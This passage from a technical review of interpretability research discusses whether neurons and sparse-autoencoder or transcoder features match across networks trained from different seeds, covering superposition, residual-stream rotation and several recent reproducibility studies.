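In a transformer, every block adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi show that weak equivalence can pass through this stream without making its axes match, because no nonlinearity acts on each axis separately. This would explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no effect of rotation on the class token, which is part of the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi's matching result applies to the hidden neurons of the MLPs and, in a modified form, to attention heads.

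*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared the residual streams of nine Pythia-70m language models trained from different seeds. The streams of two models agreed well after the rotation that best aligned them, and that rotation was about as far from the identity as a random one. The axes of the residual stream therefore seem arbitrary, as the theory predicts.

### How superposition hides shared features

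Two neurons can store three features if the features are rarely active together. For example, the features can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the neurons' outputs with its direction and applying ReLU. When only the first feature is active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU removes the two false signals. When the first two are active together, the result for each is 0.5 instead of 1, so storing the extra feature causes occasional interference.

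Rotating all three directions by the same angle leaves these readings unchanged. Networks with different seeds may therefore store the same features in different directions. Applying ReLU to the storing neurons would rule out many of these arrangements, but several may still work equally well.

Longon and colleagues describe one network that groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and another that groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. If there are six uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, the second grouping ends with (6, 1), and each neuron adds its two features, then every neuron correlates at 0.5 with its best partner. The best linear combination of all the neurons in the other layer predicts each neuron with a relative error of 0.71, so the maximum match at ε = 0.5 is empty, although both networks respond to all six features.

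Such layers also violate the first theorem's main assumption, since no linear map transforms one into the other. Superposition is thus one reason trained networks might not be linearly equivalent, but it prevents a match only if the networks mix their features differently.

To test whether networks mix features differently, Longon and colleagues examined their small artificial networks, which compress the 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 ReLU neurons and then reconstruct them. Each feature was active 10% of the time, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. They then compared neurons across two seeds by the weights each neuron gave to the features both networks had learned. Almost no neuron's weights correlated above 0.5 with those of any neuron in the other network.

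### Separating the features before matching

If neurons mix features, we could try to recover the features and match those instead. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, described earlier. It computes feature activations z from a layer's activations h and reconstructs h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h. Some versions use an L1 penalty to limit how many features are active, while a TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction.

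In principle, this can remove the whole effect of superposition. Longon and colleagues prove that if two networks mix the same sparse features, and a method recovers those features exactly, one-to-one matching gives a perfect score. Exact recovery requires the mixtures to approximately preserve the length of any sparse combination. The paper states this condition for combinations of K features, where K is the largest number active at once, but the standard theorem needs it for 2K. With K = 1, two features mixed identically would pass the paper's version even though no method could tell them apart. The six-feature example fails the 2K condition because the neurons in one network do not respond at all to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and those in the other respond only through neighbours.

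 Put simply, features 1 and 2 have exactly the same effect on the first network, so nothing in its activations can separate them.

Matching features instead of neurons raised the scores in most of Longon and colleagues' networks, but not in the smallest artificial ones or in the intermediate ResNet50 layer.

Linear prediction gave a more mixed result. One network's features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting features from features worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the largest artificial networks. Longon and colleagues suspect that the errors of the two autoencoders add up. Features also predicted activity in the human visual cortex better than neurons did, by 13.9% for a ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer, so they carry some information in a more accessible form.

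### Autoencoders also depend on their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoders' random starting weights and kept the language model, the data and the order of the data the same. They paired the features of two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

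Two autoencoders trained on an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unshared features had good explanations, so interpretable features are not always reproducible.

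If two autoencoders learn different features from the same network, a poor match between features from two different networks may be due entirely to the autoencoders. Comparing two autoencoders trained on the same network would show how high the matching score could go.

A smaller share of features matches across seeds in larger autoencoders. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched in autoencoders with 512 features, 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768. The type of autoencoder also matters. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer and also compared other types. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did.

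| Autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible type of autoencoder reconstructs the layer least well. Longer training made the TopK autoencoders more reproducible only up to a point, and about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, so the agreement between autoencoders depends on what the model has learned.

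Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features still span nearly the same subspace in every run, and that each autoencoder represents it along different axes. Two layers can similarly have the same span but different neurons. However, the subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, and two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance.

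### Features that turn out to be neurons

Some of the most reproducible features are single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one MLP neuron. They trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B.

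| Transcoder features | Shared across seeds | Neuron features among the shared |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 (30%) | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 (8%) | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 (2%) | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only doubled the number of shared features. Many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions, which helps explain why they differed between seeds. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at the neurons' directions, the share of features that at least loosely resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. Very different sets of features can therefore describe the layer about equally well.

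These results suggest that neurons are less arbitrary than many features meant to replace them. But both transcoders approximate the same MLP, so the experiment cannot show whether a second language model would have the same neurons. The small share of universal neurons in GPT-2 suggests that most neurons would differ.

### Testing what matched features do

Two features with similar directions may still do different things, because they may be active on different inputs. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* by removing a feature from a vision model's activations, separately removing the matching feature from another autoencoder, and comparing how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change, which is the same tolerance as ε = 0.5.

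Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the vision model, the layer and the number of features. None passed when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches. The test is strict, because even if two features have identical directions and equal overall strength, their contributions to the layer agree within this tolerance only when the cosine between their activations is at least about 0.88.

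Training an autoencoder on one network and applying it to another avoids the effect of the autoencoder's own random seed. McCann did this with the Pythia-70m models. An autoencoder from one model reconstructed the other's activations worse than a constant would without any adjustment. After a single rotation of the second model's activations, it explained almost as much variance as in its own model, a difference of at most 0.025.

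McCann also reports that before any rotation, 98% of decoder directions had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was above 0.9. These figures are hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models, which would typically leave the best match among several thousand directions with a cosine of only about 0.2. The autoencoders could have produced this result if they started from the same random weights and stayed close to them.

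The successful transfer is also weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. If a rotation brings the second model's activations close to the first's, any autoencoder that reconstructs the first model's activations will also reconstruct the rotated ones, whether or not its features are meaningful. The transfer therefore confirms that the two models share their geometry, but it doesn't show which directions in that geometry are the features.
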